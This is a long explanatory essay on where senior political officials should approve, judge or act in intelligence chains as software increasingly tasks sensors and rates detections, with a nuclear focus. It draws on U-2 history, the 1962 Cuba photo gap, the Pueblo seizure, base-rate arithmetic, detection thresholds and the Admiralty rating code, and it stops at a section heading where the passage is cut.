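# Senior human judgement in intelligence when AI collects and rates the information

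## The chain from sensor to leader, and where senior officials enter it

Intelligence is information that a government gathers, checks and interprets so that its leaders can decide on matters of security. It passes along a chain. A government approves collection, the gathering of raw information by satellites, aircraft, intercept stations and human agents. People or machines process what comes in and rate how far to trust it. Analysts then write an assessment, a judgement of what the information means with a stated level of confidence, and a leader decides whether to act on it. At a few points the chain stops until a senior official has made a decision. Software now does a growing share of the work between those points, so governments have to settle which stops to keep and who should decide at each one. Mistakes do the most harm when the intelligence concerns nuclear weapons.

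### One picture, from request to decision

In an invented case, a nuclear-armed state keeps missiles on trucks in a garrison of twelve sheds. An American satellite photographs the garrison one morning, and nine of the sheds are open and empty. The trucks may be on exercise, in a repair yard, or in the forest with their crews waiting for an order to fire.

The satellite took the picture because somebody had ranked the garrison above other places it could have photographed. Under the *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, a January 2021 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the President and the National Security Advisor choose the top-tier priorities for all American intelligence agencies. The 2021 text is still the latest on the Federation of American Scientists' public list of such directives. The Director approves the remaining priorities and can change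 the ranking at short notice. The Director is a political appointee confirmed by the Senate, but must by law have "extensive national security expertise", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2024).

The next step is tasking, which means telling a sensor what to look at, when and how often. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* lets the Director approve requests for national imagery satellites, rank them and resolve conflicts, unless the President orders otherwise or the Director and the Secretary of Defense agree on another arrangement. For example, if a general wants a satellite over a harbour when someone else wants it over a garrison, the Director can decide which request takes priority. Daily scheduling happens at a lower level. A Department of Defense directive gives the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency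 (NGA), which interprets the imagery, the lead from planning through to distribution. That role is also in dispute. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, describes an arrangement under which the Space Force would task a new set of satellites that track moving objects, a job NGA has historically done.

The President approved a subject, perhaps months ago, and officers turned it into a request for this picture at a set time and coordinates, but no politician has seen that request.

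A separate body, the National Reconnaissance Office, collects the image and passes it on. The Congressional Research Service's *Imagery Intelligence* described this division of labour when NGA still had an older name. NGA (2025) then uses the Maven programme to find and identify objects in imagery automatically, and it is building automated reporting into its analysts' workflow. It also sends tip-offs to collection staff, analysts and other systems, so a second sensor could in principle be pointed at the garrison before anyone has looked at the first image.

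A person or a program must then rate the find by scoring how reliable the source is and how credible its information is. A satellite doesn't lie as an agent might, but an adversary can park decoys, and the detection software has its own record of errors. Software may attach a confidence score to "shed, open, empty", but that score roughly reflects how well the pixels fit the patterns in its training data and doesn't help explain why the trucks left.

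That is a matter for the all-source analyst, who compares the picture with intercepts, agents' reports and what the garrison did in earlier years. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, studied this step for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals agency, GCHQ. They divide the British process into tasking, collection, assessment and dissemination, and note that all four can run at once. Machine learning can be used in collection or processing, and in either case they hold the assessors responsible for weighing its accuracy and error rates. The minister who reads the result does not have that responsibility. Our analyst might write, with moderate confidence, that the trucks are probably on exercise.

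The assessment then goes to the head of government, who may telephone the other side, order a second look, raise the alert level of her own forces or do nothing. Imagery can also take a shorter route. NGA runs an operations centre that evaluates new imagery and sends items to executive-branch decision-makers and military commanders, so a picture of nine empty sheds could reach the White House before anyone has compared it with the other evidence.

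### What a political checkpoint is

A political checkpoint is a point in this chain where a senior official who answers for the political consequences must make a decision before work can continue. Sending a minister a copy of the assessment does not create a checkpoint, because work continues whether or not she reads it.

The three kinds of checkpoint are permission to collect, judgement of what the material means, and the decision to act. Leaders gave blanket permission for the satellite when they set the priorities, but a government may want to make a fresh decision each time it flies a drone along the border or breaks into the garrison's computer network. Senior officials have to agree on an assessment before it becomes the government's view.

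The three roles call for different people because they require different knowledge, and because one person holding all three would have nobody to correct her. Whoever grants permission to collect needs to know what harm discovery could do, which depends on which talks are under way, how the other state treated the last incursion, and whether an ally's territory is involved. She does not need to be able to tell a missile truck from a fuel truck. Whoever judges the material needs to know the evidence and its gaps well, and to keep some distance from what leaders want to hear. A defence minister who has argued all week for a strike is badly placed to judge whether war is the reason the sheds are empty. As Hughes and colleagues recount, Lord Butler's 2004 review found that several key pre-war judgements on Iraq's weapons did not properly reflect the limits of the underlying intelligence, and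 the British standards that followed require analysis to be independent and open to audit.

The decision to act depends more on authority than on either skill. An analyst may be the best-informed person involved and still have no authority to commit the country to action. In every known system of nuclear command, according to the article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a national leader or leaders give the order and a human chain of command passes it down.

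### Political and professional judgement

Ministers, heads of government and the senior officials who act in their name make political judgements and answer for the consequences. Professional judgement is the job of analysts and officers, who answer for the quality of their work. The two overlap when a committee of senior officials settles the wording of an assessment. Elsewhere the difference is clear, though popular accounts of the Cold War often blur it.

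*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) examines thirteen cases in which states came close to using nuclear weapons, and concludes that individuals averted disaster several times, "often in disobedience of protocol and political guidance". Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel on shift in 1983, told his superiors that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. Gervase Cowell, the British intelligence service's man in Moscow, received an agreed telephone signal of attack in November 1962, judged that the Soviets had caught his agent and broken the code, and told neither London nor Washington. In June 1980 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's National Security Advisor and the one political figure in the episode, was about a minute from calling the President over a reported Soviet attack when a general rang to say that no other warning system had detected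 any missiles.

The same collection does include a case in which a political leader acted as a check. During the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, the Israeli defence minister, Moshe Dayan, asked Prime Minister Golda Meir to authorise preparations for a nuclear demonstration, and according to an aide who spoke about it decades later, she refused. She was ruling on a minister's request rather than correcting a sensor.

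So the Petrov and Cowell cases are weak evidence for putting ministers into the chain. They better support leaving a competent officer room to doubt, although Lewis and colleagues caution that someone above Petrov might well have reached the same conclusion.

### Base rate, false alarm rate and automation bias

How much doubt a warning deserves depends partly on the base rate, which is how common the thing being looked for is, leaving aside any new evidence. Someone who hears a noise downstairs at night should consider how often houses on the street are burgled before considering how much the noise sounded like a burglar.

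The false alarm rate is how often a system reports something when nothing is there. For a kitchen smoke detector, it is the share of fire-free evenings on which the alarm goes off. People easily confuse this with the share of alarms that are false, which can be far higher.

To see why, call the base rate *b*, the share of real cases that a detector catches *s*, and its false alarm rate *f*. The chance that a given alarm is real is

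*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose the trucks leave for war on one day in 10,000, and the software catches 99% of such days and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones (all invented figures). Over 10,000 daily pictures, about 27 years' worth, it will produce roughly one true alarm and a hundred false ones. Only about one alarm in a hundred is then real, even though the software is right on 99% of days. If it produced a tenth as many false alarms, still only about one alarm in eleven would be real.

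Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, works against this kind of caution. An example is a driver who follows the satnav past a sign saying the road is closed. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American lieutenant general, expects the bias to be worst in a crisis, when time is short and the evidence ambiguous. He adds that leaders may not know that software shaped the information they are given, in which case they can't allow for its influence.

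*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* considers an extreme case, in which no people are involved between the satellite and the high-confidence recommendation on the leader's desk. The leader still makes the final decision, which satisfies a promise to keep a human "in the loop", but she can base it only on what the system gave her. Her decision is then a formality, and nobody has judged the material behind it.

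### Why nuclear reconnaissance is a special case

Nuclear reconnaissance is collection aimed at another state's nuclear weapons, sites, tests and alert status. It differs from watching a harbour or a tank park first of all because the collection itself can provoke the other state. In *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, Hersman, Younis and colleagues describe a state that discovers a drone or a network intrusion close to its nuclear forces and cannot tell whether the purpose is to observe or to prepare a strike. If its arsenal is small, it may feel pressed to use its weapons before it loses them. Shanahan has a similar worry about software that can reliably find mobile launchers, since a state that can no longer hide its launchers has less reason to wait before using them.

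The first part of that sequence, though not the nuclear part, happened in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. Washington reportedly planned strikes in reply, which the President called off at the last minute. Hersman and colleagues also acknowledge that watching nuclear forces can calm a crisis by confirming that the other side is not preparing to attack. Our satellite is among the less provocative ways to do this because it crosses no airspace.

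The event to be detected is also extremely rare. Garrisons empty for exercises, but as far as anyone knows, none has ever emptied for a nuclear war. This rarity makes each alarm less likely to be correct and leaves developers with almost no real cases for testing a detector.

The time available for a decision also varies. Petrov's superiors would have had eight to ten minutes to retaliate. Shanahan points out that leaders may have days or weeks in other situations. The nine empty sheds are probably one of those, at least until a different sensor indicates a launch. A procedure that works on one of these timescales may be useless on the other.

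### The case for checkpoints and the case against

The first argument for including senior officials in the chain is that they may know context the sensors miss. A foreign minister may know that the other state gave private notice of an exercise last week, which no satellite will detect. In 1979 someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into an American warning computer. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that a system built to fuse all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the tape for a real attack, since it supplied exactly the data that an attack would. Catching the error required someone who could look outside that data, though not necessarily someone senior or political.

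Accountability is a separate reason to involve a senior official, and it holds even when the official adds no knowledge. If collection provokes a war, or a leader acts on a bad assessment, citizens should be able to find out who decided. That person can fairly be held accountable only if she had a real choice and knew what information she was basing it on.

Checkpoints may also restrain the use of intrusive sensors. In the exercises behind *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, policymakers often gave more weight to the risk of provocation than to the extra information such a sensor would bring. However, *When the world's at stake*, published by War on the Rocks, concludes from the same exercises that leaders who hold back may go without intelligence that could clear up a crisis and lower the risk of war.

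Delay is the obvious objection. Hughes and colleagues warn that checking a machine's output by hand could use up the time the machine saved, and when there are only ten minutes to decide, there may be no time to check. Senior officials also have their own biases. In one illustration from the same study, leaders fix on an early AI-enriched report of an imminent attack and stay alarmed after human analysts have judged the risk to be lower. An official with a policy to defend may go further and distort the assessment to fit it, which is known as politicisation.

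NGA expects the volume of available imagery and mapping data to triple over the next decade, while the number of ministers will stay about the same. If a senior official must approve every flagged garrison, they will have less and less time to examine each one. Hughes and colleagues also found that technical knowledge of AI varied greatly among the British decision-makers they studied. Participants repeatedly said that leaders would need a grounding in AI before basing major decisions on intelligence produced with it.

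## Political approval of reconnaissance before it is flown or tasked

The American practice of asking political leaders before a spy flight developed around the U-2, a light, single-engined plane that took photographs from about 70,000 feet. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) began flying it over the Soviet Union in July 1956, when most other ways of collecting intelligence there had failed. In the CIA's own history of the programme, *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance*, Pedlow and Welzenbach (1992) describe managers who kept pressing for more flights and a President, Dwight Eisenhower, who had doubts about allowing any.

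### Eisenhower gives and withdraws permission

A balloon project had already embarrassed Eisenhower. In December 1955 he let the Air Force send camera balloons across the Soviet bloc and China. The Air Force launched 516 balloons and got useful photographs from 34, but the flights drew strong protests. He stopped the project within weeks because he thought the irritation outweighed the gain.

Eisenhower wanted to know what would happen if a U-2 came down. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, told him that no pilot would survive and that Moscow would struggle to prove whose plane it was. The CIA also expected Soviet radar to miss the aircraft, or at worst detect it only vaguely. Its own scientific office had concluded on 28 May 1956 that the Soviets would detect the plane, though they might not track it consistently. That study seems to have had little effect on the people running the project.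 Eisenhower was therefore weighing a risk his advisers had understated, and he had no independent way to find that out.

On 21 June Eisenhower approved ten days of flights over the Soviet Union. He later added that the CIA should suspend them if it learned that the Soviets had discovered or tracked one. But radar reports took a day and a half to arrive, and his staff secretary told the CIA to keep flying at full rate until they came in. Five flights went ahead before Moscow protested on 10 July and Eisenhower ordered a halt (Richelson, 2002, *The U-2, OXCART, and the SR-71*).

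Eisenhower gave later permissions sparingly. By April 1959 no U-2 had crossed Soviet territory for more than a year, senators were talking of a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour, and the Pentagon wanted photographs to refute them. On 10 April Eisenhower tentatively approved several flights. The next day he called in the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, and Richard Bissell, who ran the U-2 project, and withdrew his approval. He agreed that the country needed the information, but he saw no hope for the future without progress in negotiation. He feared "the terrible propaganda impact" of a failed flight and did not think the photographs were worth the political damage.

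That is close to a purely political judgement. It depended on what Eisenhower hoped to get from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and nobody at the CIA could make it for him. He could also be persuaded, and in July he allowed one flight over the Soviet missile range at Tyuratam after Secretary of State Christian Herter backed the CIA.

In February 1960 President Eisenhower told a board of advisers that his reputation for honesty was his great asset at the coming summit in Paris, and that a captured U-2 on show in Moscow would ruin it. He still approved a flight for March and later extended its deadline to 10 April. He then approved another for April and extended that deadline to 1 May.

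Meanwhile the risk had grown. In mid-March Bissell received an Air Force assessment that the newest Soviet anti-aircraft missile had a high probability of hitting a plane at 70,000 feet if the missile crew had enough warning. Soviet radar then tracked the 9 April flight from early on. Pedlow and Welzenbach fault Bissell for not recommending that the flights stop.

Cloud delayed the last flight from 28 April to 1 May, the final day it was permitted. That day was also a Soviet holiday, and so few military aircraft were flying that radar operators could easily follow the plane. A missile disabled it near Sverdlovsk, the Soviets captured the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, and the summit collapsed on 16 May.

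Dulles (1960), in *Statement by Mr. Allen W. Dulles to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee*, insisted there had been no laxity in the chain of command. He said that higher authority approved programmes of one or more missions and that he ordered the individual flights, giving the order for this one on the afternoon of 30 April. His account is probably accurate, but it also shows the weakness of the arrangement. The President had accepted the risk when he set the deadline. The officials who saw the risk rise afterwards already had approval to fly, and apparently nothing obliged them to consult him again.

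### The procedure after 1960

The loss made the process more formal. A committee from the intelligence agencies and armed services ranked the targets, and the CIA planned a route. For any flight over closed territory, the CIA then put a binder known as a "black book" before the Special Group, a committee of senior officials attached to the National Security Council. It contained the justification for the flight, maps of the targets, flight times and emergency landing sites. In its first submission for Cuba, in 1960, the CIA also stressed that a U-2 whose engine failed over the island could glide to Florida.

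The Special Group consisted of the CIA director, the second-ranking official at the Defense Department, a senior State Department official and a presidential adviser. It could refuse proposed flights, and its decision was usually final, though contested cases sometimes went to the President. It approved either a number of flights or a monthly rate. In October 1960 the group allowed two flights over Cuba, and from May 1962 it allowed at least two a month.

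Most military flights went through another approval process. From 1961 a centre under the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, handled about 500 reconnaissance missions a month and graded each one Critical, Sensitive, Unique or Routine. The Joint Chiefs decided most of them, and only the most sensitive went up to the Special Group. This sorting was unavoidable, since spending five minutes on each mission would have taken about 42 hours a month. But the grade an officer gave a mission largely determined whether a politician considered it.

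The same group also supervised covert operations, where it had another purpose. In *The President's Office*, a 1976 U.S. Senate investigation, former CIA director Richard Helms describes the group as a "circuit-breaker", meant to keep the President from being held responsible when an operation went wrong. This conflicts with the argument from accountability, because a committee can give senior people a real decision to make and also make it harder for citizens to find out who made it. In May 1960, by contrast, Eisenhower had turned down Dulles's offer to resign and publicly taken full responsibility.

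### A refusal over China, August 1964

In June 1964 the Special Group became the 303 Committee. Its meeting on 6 August that year shows how a flight could be refused. John McCone, the CIA director, wanted a U-2 flight over "high priority targets" in South China. An approaching hurricane was about to bring two days of reasonably clear weather, and he did not expect another opportunity for some time.

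According to McCone's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964), the deputies from Defense and State both approved the proposed reconnaissance. But Defense Secretary Robert McNamara opposed it, and the State deputy thought Secretary of State Dean Rusk did too. McGeorge Bundy, the President's national security adviser, telephoned President Johnson from the meeting room, and Johnson said he would decide later that day. McCone went to see McNamara, who was "unalterably opposed". American aircraft had bombed North Vietnam the day before, and McNamara did not want Hanoi or Beijing to see a further provocation.

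The next morning Bundy told McCone that Rusk was equally firm against the flight, even though Rusk's deputy favoured it and the risk was comparatively low. Bundy expected Johnson to follow his two secretaries, neither of whom had been at the meeting, so he decided on his own initiative not to take the matter back to the President. The flight lapsed without the committee voting it down, and McCone's record contains no decision by Johnson.

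This account comes from the side that lost the argument, though nothing in it looks implausible. The objection was a legitimate political one, based on how two governments would interpret the flight in that particular week. The procedure was still poor, because the only elected official involved had said he would decide and nobody asked him again.

The memorandum does not record whether the targets were nuclear. Richelson notes that nuclear sites were among the priorities for U-2 flights over China in this period. He also describes a lunch on 15 September 1964 at which Rusk saw little value in advance notice of China's first nuclear test, which took place a month later. A senior official at this checkpoint can therefore weigh the risk and sometimes also say that the information would not change what he does.

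### What caution cost in Cuba

The best-documented cost of the checkpoint comes from the autumn of 1962, when the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba.

| Date in 1962 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 August | A U-2 photographs western Cuba; analysts find at least eight anti-aircraft missile sites |
| 5 September | A flight along the island finds three more sites and a modern fighter |
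| 10 September | Rusk and Bundy restrict the flights |
| 17 September | Cloud spoils the next flight |
| 26 and 29 September | Flights over eastern Cuba and the Bay of Pigs area find four more anti-aircraft sites |
| 5 and 7 October | Flights along the coast find another five |
| 9 October | The Special Group and President Kennedy approve a flight over San Cristóbal, in the west |
| 14 October | A U-2 photographs nuclear-capable missiles there |

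The anti-aircraft sites alarmed Washington because they held the type of missile that had shot down Powers. An Air Force U-2 had strayed over the Soviet island of Sakhalin on 30 August, and another U-2 had been lost over China on 8 September. At the meeting two days later, the CIA wanted two long flights over the parts of Cuba it had not yet covered. Rusk objected that losing a plane on a route through both Cuban and international airspace would weaken America's claim to fly over international waters. The officials settled on two short flights across the island and two offshore, avoiding known missile sites. *Cuban Missile Crisis Redux* describes Rusk and Bundy as jumpy and unconvinced that the anti-aircraft missiles were more than what Moscow usually gave an ally.

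The CIA therefore had no fresh coverage of western Cuba for 46 days. Holland (2005) argues in *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* that this gap delayed the discovery of the missiles. Barrett and Holland (2012), in *Blind over Cuba*, trace the gap and the congressional investigation that followed, and include a chapter called "Obscuring the photo gap". McCone, by contrast, wrote in February 1963 that bad weather alone had caused the delay. Pedlow and Welzenbach counter with an October 1962 memorandum that attributed part of the delay to a pause in flights after the loss over China. McCone had also complained to the Special Group on 4 October 1962 that its rule about missile sites confined him to the south-eastern quarter of the island.

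The dates show roughly what caused each part of the delay. Until 26 September, weather and the pause would probably have prevented good photographs whatever Rusk and Bundy had decided. The U-2 then flew four times in twelve days, each time away from the suspect area. The restrictions were the main cause of this part of the delay, which lasted about two weeks, from 26 September to the approval on 9 October. The last five days were spent waiting for clear skies and settling a quarrel that ended with the Air Force taking over the flights from the CIA.

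A flight over San Cristóbal in late September might have found missiles or only cleared ground. Kennedy saw the evidence on 16 October and still had six days to choose his response in private, so he lost time but kept the initiative. The caution also had a basis, since the estimate presented to the Special Group on 9 October put the odds of losing a U-2 over Cuba at one in six. The Soviets did shoot one down on 27 October, killing Major Rudolph Anderson.

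Evidence from people on the ground finally helped persuade the officials. Keeley (2022) argues that reports from agents in Cuba led to the 14 October flight, and the target committee's request of 6 October did cite such sightings. (Keeley is wrong that no U-2 had flown over Cuba since August, as the September flights show.) A checkpoint that restricts one kind of collection needs a quick way to reconsider the restriction when another kind produces new evidence.

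### Two missions that nobody looked at hard enough

On the day Anderson died, another U-2 flew into Soviet airspace by accident. It had left Alaska for the North Pole to collect airborne debris from Soviet nuclear tests. Soviet fighters went up after it, and American fighters armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles went up to escort it home. On 28 October Khrushchev pointed out in a letter to Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have taken such a plane for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy replied the same day that the pilot had made a serious navigational error on the way home, and he expressed regret.

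The Air Force kept its sampling flights going through the Cuban missile crisis. They were supposed to stay outside Soviet territory and looked routine, as they probably were in an ordinary month. Rusk and Bundy had worried in September about the U-2 that strayed over Sakhalin, but they applied the lesson to Cuba, and nobody extended it to the Arctic flights.

The USS Pueblo, a Navy ship that intercepted radio signals, sailed towards North Korea in January 1968. Military planners had rated the risk of her mission as minimal, largely because she would stay in international waters. The 303 Committee approved the mission along with the rest of the month's reconnaissance schedule. In late December the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had pointed out that North Korea was becoming more aggressive at sea, but the rating did not change. On 23 January North Korean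 forces seized the ship, killing one sailor and holding the other 82 men for eleven months. In 1969 a House Armed Services subcommittee criticised how the risk had been handled.

Political approval existed on paper for the Pueblo's mission, but it was a weak check. The approvers received a risk rating based on where the ship would be, although the danger depended on how North Korea was behaving that winter.

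### When software sets the pace

A committee can approve a flight quickly when it has to. Bundy reached the President by phone within one meeting, and the Special Group cleared the San Cristóbal flight in a single sitting. But a committee could not do this hundreds of times a day, and software that tasks sensors could easily generate requests at that rate.

It is hard to tell from public evidence how far this has gone. NGA's tip-offs to other systems are one sign. In July 2025 NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory tested software on a small satellite that looked ahead along its orbit, detected cloud and calculated in about 90 seconds where to point the camera. The test was civil, but it addressed the same problem, cloud, that spoiled the U-2 flight of 17 September 1962. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the spy satellites, has acknowledged a programme called Sentient that reportedly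 helps to decide where satellites look, though the papers it has released are heavily redacted.

The public record doesn't show how often military software redirects a sensor without a person's approval, or whether anyone has written political limits into that software. It contains even less about drones near a hostile border, and almost nothing about cyber collection, where a program might move from one computer to the next in seconds.

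A U-2 flight needed a go-ahead from a CIA official within hours of take-off, usually because of the weather. This gave someone a last chance to reconsider the flight, though nobody had designed it as a safeguard. Software can check the cloud cover and launch without that delay, which removes the safeguard.

It also changes the total risk. If each flight has a chance *p* of causing an incident, and the flights are independent, the chance of at least one incident in *n* flights is

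1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Suppose a drone patrol has one chance in 1,000 of ending in an interception. Ten patrols a month carry about a 1% risk of at least one interception. If software finds good reasons to fly 300 a month, that risk rises to about 26%, although each patrol is no more dangerous than before. A minister who approved "low-risk patrols" has then accepted a much higher monthly risk that she never considered.

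### A standing permission with limits

The practical answer is to approve limits in advance and let the software work within them. One precedent is from October 1962, when the Air Force received blanket approval, once the missiles were found, to fly as many missions as it needed to cover Cuba without returning to the Special Group. That December, Kennedy approved guidelines for later flights. In Richelson's summary, they listed the information wanted in order of priority and gave high-altitude flights preference over low ones. According to the U.S. Senate report, President Ford's 1976 reorganisation had the National Security Council review sensitive collection missions twice a year.

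For the invented missile garrison in the previous section, with its twelve sheds, a permission might read as follows. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Term | For the garrison |
|---|---|
| Place | The garrison and the roads within 50 km; drones stay at least 30 km outside the border |
| Method | Passive satellites and unarmed drones; no entry into computer networks |
| Tempo | Twelve satellite images a day and ten drone patrols a month |
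| Events that void it | An interception or formal protest; the loss of any reconnaissance craft in the region; a change in either side's nuclear alert; the opening of talks; six hours without reports on how the other side is reacting |
| Expiry | 30 days, with a new statement of risk before renewal |
| Always goes up | Crossing the border; entering a network linked to nuclear forces; any new type of sensor; following the trucks continuously after they leave |

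Several of these terms address failures described above. In June 1956 Bissell relied on an older permission for Air Force flights over Eastern Europe to authorise the first U-2 mission there. He had told Eisenhower of his plan, but managers under pressure tend to interpret permissions broadly. Software set to maximise coverage would also apply them broadly unless someone had specified the method as well as the place.

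The six-hour rule comes from July 1956, when flights continued because the evidence that might have stopped them had not yet arrived. Under this permission, patrols stop when information is missing. Software may be better than people at obeying such a rule because it has no reputation that depends on the next flight. The check should run in a separate program from the one that chooses targets, so that a fault in one doesn't disable the other.

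Other events will never appear in sensor data. Eisenhower withdrew his permission in April 1959 because he hoped for negotiations, and a machine could not have learned of those hopes from radar reports. A duty officer at the foreign ministry should therefore be able to suspend permission alone, at any hour, by telephone, but only the minister should be able to restore it. Suspending too readily would mean missing some photographs, possibly important ones, as happened over Cuba, so the minister should have to rule on any suspension within a day.

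Expiry dates have a drawback too, because a permission that is about to run out encourages people to fly on a bad day. The deadline of 1 May 1960 left Bissell's team with one last day, and they used it, though it would be unfair to blame the loss on the deadline alone. Making renewal routine when nothing has changed, and not letting unused patrols carry over, would ease some of that pressure.

The tempo limit will draw the most complaints. If the sheds empty after the month's ten patrols have been flown, the software will get no information from the air just when its operators most want it. One remedy is a small reserve of patrols that a senior officer on duty can release, with a report to the minister the same day. A large reserve would make the limit ineffective.

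### Do satellites need permission at all?

A passive satellite only receives light or radio signals. It doesn't enter any country's airspace, it has no pilot who could be captured, and the state being observed can't distinguish one photograph from the next. On this view, requiring political approval before tasking a satellite would cause delay without protecting anyone.

The history mostly supports this. In February 1962 American intelligence chiefs considered sending a U-2 over Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East, but on McCone's recommendation they asked for satellite coverage instead. Officials treated the satellite as less politically risky. The committee that ranked targets after 1960 covered satellites as well as aircraft, but ranking a target is different from judging whether photographing it might cause a dispute. Leaders' approval of the general priorities seems enough for individual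 photographs.

The objection is weaker when software can combine individually harmless images to follow every missile truck from hour to hour, which raises Shanahan's worry about launchers that can no longer hide. Political leaders should decide whether to track another state's launchers continuously. They need to make that decision once, before the tracking begins, and again if relations change.

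A checkpoint also belongs wherever passive collection would automatically trigger intrusive collection, such as when a satellite image sends a drone towards the border or a program into the garrison's network. The satellite can keep taking pictures while the minister decides.

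## How machines process and rate what is collected

A satellite picture of the missile garrison goes to software before it goes to an analyst. By May 2025, NGA's software was producing millions of detections a day, according to Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then ran the agency (*VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, 2025). No workforce could look at them all, so programs select the few that a person sees. People decided how those programs would select, usually long before the satellite took the picture, and they may not have thought of it as a decision about intelligence.

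### From picture to flag

The image arrives as a very large file. In an interview with The Cipher Brief, Whitworth estimated that the object his analysts want fills about 0.02% of the picture, and its owners have often hidden it. By comparison, a traveller's face fills about 80% of an airport passport camera's view. To find such a small object in a large image, software cuts the scene into small squares, called tiles, and examines each one.

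The first human choice is the order in which to process pictures. Whitworth told the Defense Writers Group (2024), a forum for reporters in Washington, that detections were rising steeply while NGA's computing power was stuck at about its 2016 or 2017 level, which slowed the work. When pictures have to wait in a queue, someone has ranked them, and those of a low-ranked garrison may not be processed in time to be useful.

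A model then compares each tile with patterns it learned from labelled examples. Analysts made those labels, so they decided what counts as a missile launcher. If they left out trucks under tarpaulins, the software will probably not detect them. Whitworth said labelling takes extra time from the same people who watch for signs of attack.

Written messages go through a similar step, in which a language model extracts names, places and dates. Suppose an agent reports that a driver's cousin heard the trucks would leave on Thursday. If the program's designer chose fields only for unit, place and date, the program will record the trucks and the day but omit that the claim came from the cousin, which was the best reason to doubt it.

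The model scores each item it finds. Items that score above a threshold go to a person, and the rest go into an archive. Setting the threshold looks more like a policy decision than any other choice in the process, but an engineer or a programme manager is likely to make it, partly based on how many flagged items the analysts can review.

Finally, a program merges the flags with other reports into one picture. Its designers have set how close in time and place two reports must be for the program to treat them as describing the same truck, and how much weight it gives each kind of source. The Soviet Union tried something similar in the 1980s with Operation RYaN, which fed signs of a coming nuclear attack into a computer model. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that NGA was running at least three tests of models that combine images with text.

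In August 2024 NGA announced a trial scheme to accredit models, in which assessors examine how a programme developed and tested its model. By May 2025 it had accredited two. In the same speech Whitworth praised a field system that lets military units train a new model in hours or days. That speed is hard to reconcile with the pace of accreditation unless most models built in the field go unaccredited or the scheme becomes much faster.

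### A million tiles

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of a threshold. Software searches a region divided into 1,000,000 tiles, 50 of which contain a mobile launcher. It detects 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other tiles. That gives about 47 correct flags and 1,000 false ones, which would take analysts many hours to review. Only about 5% of the flags are correct, and the software misses two or three launchers.

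Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other:

| Threshold | Launchers detected | False alarm rate | False flags | Share of flags that are real | Launchers missed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 1% | 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| Middle | 95% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 5% | 2.5 |
| High | 70% | 0.01% | 100 | 26% | 15 |

Engineering can't determine which row is right. An analyst counting launchers for an arms control report might prefer the high threshold, since she can look again next week. During a crisis, 15 missed launchers could be the ones that matter, but analysts could also overlook them among 10,000 false flags. Someone accountable for both missed launchers and false flags should choose the row, and should choose again when a crisis begins. That person can do this without understanding the software, but needs a table like this one with real numbers.

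A second sensor helps greatly, but only if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose radar with the same error rates checks all 1,047 flags from the middle row. It passes about 45 of the real launchers and only one false flag, so about 98% of the remaining flags are real launchers.

### The Admiralty code

Intelligence services were rating information long before software did it for them. The Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO still uses, gives each report a letter for its source and a number for its content. The wording varies slightly between editions. A US Army version from the 1970s reads:

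| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtfully true |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The letter reflects mainly how often the source has been right before. The number is a judgement of whether this particular claim is true, given everything else that is known. An agent with an excellent record who reports something nobody else believes might get an A4. Raters are supposed to make the two judgements separately.

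In practice, raters mostly don't judge the reliability of a source separately from the accuracy of its information. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes an Army field exercise in which 87% of all ratings paired a letter with its matching number, such as A1, B2 or C3. B2 alone made up 74%. A rating that is the same three times in four is of very little use to a reader. In a later test, officers on an intelligence course differed from their school's answer on credibility about half the time, and a decision diagram meant to help made no difference.

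Samet asked 37 Army captains, all near the end of an intelligence course, how likely a report was to be true under each label. For a "fairly reliable" source, their answers ranged from 40% to 80%. The captains ranked the combined codes in much the same order but disagreed about how good a report with a given code was. Twenty-seven of them expected the letter and number ratings to be correlated, although the Army manual treats them as independent.

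More recent work finds that analysts can also rank reports differently depending on the question they are asked. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) tested 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public. The analysts thought a report rated E1 (unreliable source, confirmed information) was more likely to be accurate than one rated A5 (excellent source, improbable information), but they considered the A5 information more trustworthy. An official who asks "can we trust this?" may therefore get a different answer from one who asks "is this true?", even from the same analyst.

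Samet suggested replacing the two scales with a single number for the chance that a report is true. Twenty-one of his captains liked the idea of a single scale and 16 didn't. A model's confidence score looks like the number he had in mind, and it removes the argument over what "fairly reliable" means. But it loses the old code's separation of source from content, and the F and 6 ratings that let a rater record that she cannot judge. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning (2026)*, a position paper, points out that a language model has no natural way to abstain, because it was trained to continue text.

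### What a score of 90% means

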